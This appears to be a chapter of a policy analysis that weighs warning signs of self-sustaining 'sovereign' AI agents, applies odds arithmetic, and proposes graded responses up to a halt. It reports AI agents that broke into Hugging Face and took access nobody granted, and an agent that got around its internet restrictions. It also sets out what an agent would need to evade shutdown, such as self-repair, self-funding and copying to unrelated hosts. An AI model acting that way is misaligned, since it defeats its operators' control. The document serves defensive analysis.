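| Symantec's "Skynet" | Breaking in, on its operators' orders | Resources: a design for living on stolen model access, which nobody saw working |
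| November outages | None | None on present evidence, although Mullin's claim concerned self-maintenance |

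## Combining the signs and deciding what they justify

Each of the 2026 incidents gave evidence about one or two signs, and most tests do the same. The composite danger requires several abilities in one system, so someone who has judged each sign separately still has to work out what they mean together.

### What each ability needs from the others

No sign on the list is enough by itself. If Dana, the bookkeeping program, could repair itself but earned nothing, it would run only until its owner stopped paying the rent. A million dollars wouldn't keep it running either if it couldn't repair itself, because it would stop when its disk first filled up and then couldn't hire anyone to restart it.

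A rich program could avoid this by paying a maintenance company in advance. It would still depend on people, but that keeps it under control only if they know what they are keeping running. A sponsor who dislikes what Dana is doing can cut it off, but a contractor who thinks Dana is an ordinary client has no reason to.

| What the program can do | What it lacks | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
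| Repair itself | Resources | Whoever pays for the server |
| Pay its own way | Self-repair | An ordinary fault, or the people it pays for repairs |
| Both | Copies elsewhere | The company that rents it the server |
| Both, and copy itself to unrelated hosts | Nothing on this list | Many hosts acting together |

Only resources are strictly necessary, whether granted, earned or taken, because software can't run without a computer. Over time the system must also be able to repair itself, unless somebody else does the repairs. Passing as a human and replacing professionals can help, but neither is necessary, since a system that steals computing power doesn't need clients.

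Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, argue that an agent can inherit resistance to being overridden from decentralised infrastructure, which no single company controls. Even a fairly simple agent could therefore be hard to stop if it held its own keys and ran on such a network, and testing the agent in a laboratory would not reveal this.

### How far four signs should move a belief

The signs also matter as evidence about what kind of system someone is dealing with. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and that each sign is twice as likely to appear if it is. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and each independent sign doubles them:

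new odds = old odds × 2^*n*

where *n* is the number of signs.

| Signs seen | Odds | Chance that the system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None considered yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Four independent signs | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Four signs that always come together | 2 to 9 | 18% |

The signs are independent only if, among dangerous systems, one that shows the first sign is no more likely to show the second than one that doesn't, and the same is true among harmless systems. If the four signs always appear together, the first already implies the other three, so seeing them adds no evidence.

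The real signs are probably much closer to the last row than to the one above it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a far longer time horizon than earlier models and was far better at installing copies of a model, probably because its general capability had improved. If one general capability drives all four signs, seeing all four in a new model is mostly one piece of evidence. For instance, if each sign after the first were only 1.2 times as likely in a dangerous system, the four together would raise a 10% probability of danger to 28%.

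A common cause also makes the abilities more likely to appear together. Suppose each of four abilities has a 50% chance of appearing within a year. If they are independent, the chance of getting all four is about 6%. If one capability drives them all, the chance is 50%, and there may be no time to prepare between the first and the last. So people should count correlated signs as weak evidence that a system is dangerous, but plan for them to appear together.

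The factor of two is a guess, and giving it to every sign is a simplification. Doing an accountant's work barely separates dangerous systems from harmless ones, because most software that does it will be an ordinary product. An agent copying itself to a stranger's server without being asked is much more informative. If this were 20 times as likely in a dangerous system as in a harmless one, seeing it once would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 69%, more than four independent signs with a factor of two would.

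A missing sign should lower the estimated probability that a system is dangerous. If a sign appears in 80% of dangerous systems and 40% of harmless ones, its absence reduces a 10% probability to about 4%. This applies only if somebody ran a test that would have found the sign.

### CNAS's sovereign agents

The fullest attempt to treat these abilities as one combined threat is *Sovereign Agents*, a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. According to Digi24, Hayum distinguishes persistent agents, which escape control during a task, from sovereign agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely. A persistent agent in this sense need not be good at staying in operation. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face count as persistent rather than sovereign because they were trying to pass a test, which would eventually have ended.

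Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, lists seven capabilities from the report. An AI agent writes this blog, so the details need some caution, although its account of the main distinction matches the press coverage. Two capabilities make up minimal sovereignty:

- keeping its own model and computing running;
- changing its own goals.

Expanded sovereignty adds five more:

- acquiring resources;
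- spreading copies across many machines;
- coordinating with other agents;
- resisting shutdown;
- improving itself.

Passing as a human and replacing professionals are not on this list, which makes sense because they are helpful but not necessary. The unusual item is changing goals, since the self-sovereign agent Qu and colleagues describe keeps whatever goal its developer gave it. If all of Dana's clients left and Dana began selling spam to pay its rent, Qu and colleagues would call that a change of strategy. By CNAS's standard, it might be a step towards sovereignty, because Dana would have put its survival ahead of the bookkeeping.

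According to Digi24, Hayum sees three ways in which an agent could become sovereign:

1. Somebody tells it to survive.
2. Somebody gives it a task so long or difficult that it never ends.
3. It concludes that staying in existence is the best way to carry out its task.

The first two don't require the machine's own goals to change. Conway's automatons, which supposedly stop existing when they can't pay, are an attempt at the first. Tests of what models do unprompted would reveal little about either, because the dangerous instruction comes from a person. Someone watching for sovereign agents should therefore also look at what people ask agents to do.

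According to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, Hayum makes eight recommendations. He wants AI developers and government agencies to test for sovereign agents and study them in secure environments. He also calls for a public-private group, and for new laws that strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems. He wants international limits on releasing open-weight models, and liability for people who develop or release sovereign agents. Hermes adds mandatory incident reporting and kill switches.

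Hermes objects that the framing claims more than the evidence supports, and quotes the report's hedge: "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." The objection has some merit, since nobody has confirmed that a sovereign agent exists. But Hermes also thinks every recommendation would be useful today, and most would indeed help against ordinary criminals who use AI.

In Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, Dean Ball points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not copy their weights or look for replacement computing power, as they would have done if they had aimed to survive a shutdown. He calls them rogue but not sovereign, which matches Hayum's classification. Ball also expects sovereign agents to exist eventually. The two disagree about remedies, because Ball doubts that banning open models would help.

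Limits on open-weight models would have more effect if China joined them, since several of the strongest models are Chinese. Beijing has announced draft export controls that may signal a shift away from its support for open weights, according to CNAS's *Featured Reports*. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so limits would work only if they began before someone released a small model that could maintain itself. Anthropic's researchers think such models may be close.

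The proposed public-private group also has a mixed precedent. Hermes reports that it is modeled on the Conficker Working Group, in which technology companies and security researchers fought a computer worm in 2009. The group largely kept the worm's makers from sending it new instructions, but millions of machines stayed infected. A sovereign agent wouldn't wait for instructions, so defenders would have to clean up other people's computers, the task the Conficker group found hardest.

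### How much warning people get

All these plans assume some time between a warning sign and the harm. In his 2020 article on warning signs of human-level AI, which he called canaries, Oren Etzioni wrote that once one appeared there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and agree on red lines before AI reached that level.

If the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 counts as the collapse of his dialogue canary, the timing has favored his view. Scientists proposed red lines in Beijing in 2024, but off-switches took longer. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" their systems, according to The Western Journal's *Concerns Mount as Powerful AI Model Commits Autonomous Hack*. People had more than three and a half years to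 act after ChatGPT's release, but the bill came only after an accident.

In a LessWrong reply that reprints Etzioni's article, Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that there would be ample time. A canary doesn't determine how long the next step will take. Narrower abilities have advanced quickly, which supports his doubt. Success at installing a working copy of a model rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart. OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" cybersecurity capability in February 2026 and put another at "Critical", its top level, in September. Seven to nine months is enough for two or three rounds of quarterly tests but far too short for most legislation. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and its duties took effect later.

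Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks people would not agree on a warning even if they had time to act on it. His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes an experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a waiting room. Three-quarters of people who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm's main function is to make it socially acceptable to leave. He argues that there will be no such alarm for human-level AI, because experts will keep disagreeing until very late about how far away it is.

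He also describes asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident machines could not do within two years. One chose high scores on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Language models reached about 90% on a standard set in 2019. Etzioni's trophy puzzle is closely related to one of these schemas. Alexa failed it in 2020, but research models had shown the ability he was checking for the year before, so testing the wrong product can miss a sign that has already appeared.

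The events of 2026 only partly support Yudkowsky's argument. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* quotes OpenAI calling the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and in September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly agreed that AI development needed pacing. That is more agreement between rivals than his argument suggests. But observers still disagree about whether the attack revealed a dangerous tendency in the agents or just careless staff. Two months later, outages with no known link to self-maintaining software led people to panic-buy generators. People were alarmed in both cases, but their alarm did not establish what had happened.

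*AGI is not a milestone*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for watching how much power people give AI systems rather than how capable the systems are. In their view, no capability threshold brings sudden effects, because AI changes the world only as organisations put it to use, and that takes years. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) are more worried, but their *Loss of Control Playbook* reaches a similar practical conclusion. It recommends controlling where an AI works, what tools it has and what it may do, since people can act on those things today.

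The incidents provide good support for this. Closing the internet connection that people had left open by mistake would have prevented all three of Claude's break-ins, however capable the models were. OpenAI's agents are a harder case because they took access nobody had given them, which a weaker system in the same position could not have done. Permissions stop only systems that can't get around them, so people need capability tests to know how much to rely on permissions.

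### How intelligence agencies watch for attacks

Military intelligence has long dealt with this problem through a practice called indications and warning. Analysts list in advance the steps an opponent would probably take before attacking, such as calling up reservists or moving fuel to the border. They check the list regularly and raise the alert when several items change. They give more weight to steps that are hard to fake and rare in peacetime. For the same reason, an unrequested copy carries more weight than a job done by software.

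The practice can fail even when the indicators are visible. Israel raised its alert in spring 1973, fearing an Egyptian attack, but none came. When Egyptian and Syrian forces massed again that October, Israeli intelligence judged war unlikely until almost the last moment. Analysts were too attached to a theory about when Egypt would fight, and the earlier alarm had made another expensive mobilisation harder to justify.

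A similar list for self-sustaining software would consist of things that somebody outside an AI company could notice:

- a transfer as large as a set of model weights, between machines that have no reason to exchange one;
- a server that runs a language model for no identifiable customer;
- software changes that no engineer wrote or approved;
- new administrator accounts that nobody admits to creating;
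- infected machines that become infected again soon after cleaning.

Each of these signs has innocent explanations, so one would justify an inquiry and several on the same network would justify disconnecting it. No single company sees all of them, which is the best argument for Hayum's public-private group. A hosting company might see the transfer, for example, while a payment firm sees the account that paid for the server.

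Identifying the culprit may take longer than detecting the attack. In an exercise by RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, officials had to respond to a cyberattack without knowing who was behind it. The attackers turned out to be uncontrolled AI agents. Hugging Face also didn't know who was behind July's attack when it announced the attack. Officials should therefore decide which responses they can take without knowing who or what is responsible. For example, they could isolate a network, but they would need to know the culprit before retaliating against a foreign government.

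Jacob Stokes of CNAS applies the same thinking to rival countries. He wants Washington to start assessing what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures against China's work on human-level AI, up to bombing data centres, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. Settling the standard of proof before a crisis is sensible, but satellite photographs of a data centre can't show what its software can do. The evidence would therefore be weakest for bombing, which is the only response that couldn't be undone and the one Stokes himself calls the most dangerous.

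### Commitments made in advance

AND Magazine's article claims that a line "was drawn long ago" and that AI has now crossed it. Even if that is right, nobody had agreed on what should follow. An if-then commitment settles this by attaching a stated action to a threshold before anyone reaches it. For example:

> If a system repairs 80 of the 100 planted faults, the developer will remove the system's administrator rights on all live servers within seven days and restore them only after outside testers confirm that staff can stop every copy of it.

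Such commitments let people with very different expectations agree, since someone who thinks a system won't reach 80 for decades loses nothing by signing. The commitments also move the decision to a time when no product launch depends on it. But a company that writes its own commitment can usually change it later.

Anthropic did this in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace, but it could have foreseen competition when it made the pledge. In November, after removing the pledge, it told investors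 that it had met its threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's framework led to restrictions on a model that reached Critical, its top level, but didn't keep the model off the market. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability for GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters. This was a good example of acting before it was certain that a model had reached a threshold. On September 1 the company confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group gets the full capability.

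OpenAI's more drastic steps followed accidents:

| Date in 2026 | What prompted it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August | The Hugging Face attack | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held its largest planned run until August 28 |
| September 20–25 | An agent in training got around its internet restrictions | Announced a pause in other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
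| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Shelved the public release planned for October |

The first entry comes from Axios and from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the second from the Press Trust of India, and the third from a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. Anthropic has also slowed down at times. In August it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, and Mathur reports that it has pushed its next model back to January.

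*Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, an essay in War on the Rocks, warns that the industry's calls for pacing may become "performative restraint". A two-week pause could well fit that description, since the company chose when it began and ended, and outsiders could check little in between. Shelving a model is harder to dismiss as performative because it costs the company sales. Still, these pauses depended on executives' judgment after something had gone wrong, which would be too late if a system caused irreversible harm on its first escape.

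In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, propose a commitment that companies might find easier to keep than a pledge to stop. The government would first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed that threshold would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. The researchers are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they want preparations that have few drawbacks or bring clear benefits even if the danger never appears. Outsiders would have to be able to see how the company was using its processors and staff, or it could relabel the risky work.

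### From closer monitoring to a halt

The response should grow with the evidence, because stopping a useful system over a vague report would be wasteful and merely monitoring an escaped one would be reckless. Stix and colleagues grade loss of control itself in this way, by how severe it is and how long it lasts. The ladder below does the same for the evidence, using the thresholds proposed for each sign:

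| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| An unverified report, or one surprising test result | Repeat the test, preserve the records and bring in outsiders |
| One sign reaches its level for action | Test more often, limit permissions and practise shutting the system down |
| One sign reaches its threshold | Require human approval for the actions that depend on that ability, and keep the weights private |
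| One system reaches the thresholds for both resources and replication, or for most of the signs | Stop using it outside secure tests, and halt the training of stronger versions |
| A system is running outside its operators' control | Shut down every copy within reach, and alert hosting and payment companies |

Practising a shutdown takes little enough effort that organisations can start now. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. The agents have to be working as a team during the drill, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. Before July's attack, a drill might also have shown OpenAI that it could overlook a running version of a model.

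False alarms do more harm when the response is stronger. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was concern that Washington held a "kill switch" over other countries' AI. Governments that fear being cut off have more reason to build their own models, which may be harder to monitor. In a March 2026 submission to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hayum, Egan and Withers warned that too much caution could stall the use of AI agents, while too little could let them advance unchecked until a serious breach.

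A simple rule can balance these costs. If a response costs *C* and would prevent a share *f* of a loss *L*, it is worth taking when the chance of danger is above

*C* / (*f* × *L*)

Suppose a dangerous system would cause $100 billion of damage. The responses in this example build on one another, so each share is in addition to what the earlier responses prevent:

| Response | Cost | Further share of the damage prevented | Worth taking above |
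|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | $10 million | 1% | 1% |
| Restricting permissions and access | $3 billion | 20% | 15% |
| Halting | $16 billion | 40% | 40% |

The starting estimate of 10% justifies only monitoring. One sign raises the estimate to 18%, which also justifies restrictions. Four independent signs would raise it to 64% and justify a halt, but four signs that always occur together would leave it at 18%. Someone who treated those four as independent would therefore call for a halt when the evidence supports only restrictions.

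The rule is most sensitive to the size of the loss. If the damage were $1 trillion, halting would be worth its cost at any probability above 4%. The starting estimate is already higher than that, so halting would be justified without any warning sign. People who agree on every test result can still disagree about a pause because they assume different losses. When they set the thresholds, they should write down how large a loss they are trying to prevent, or they may argue about the evidence when they actually disagree about the loss.
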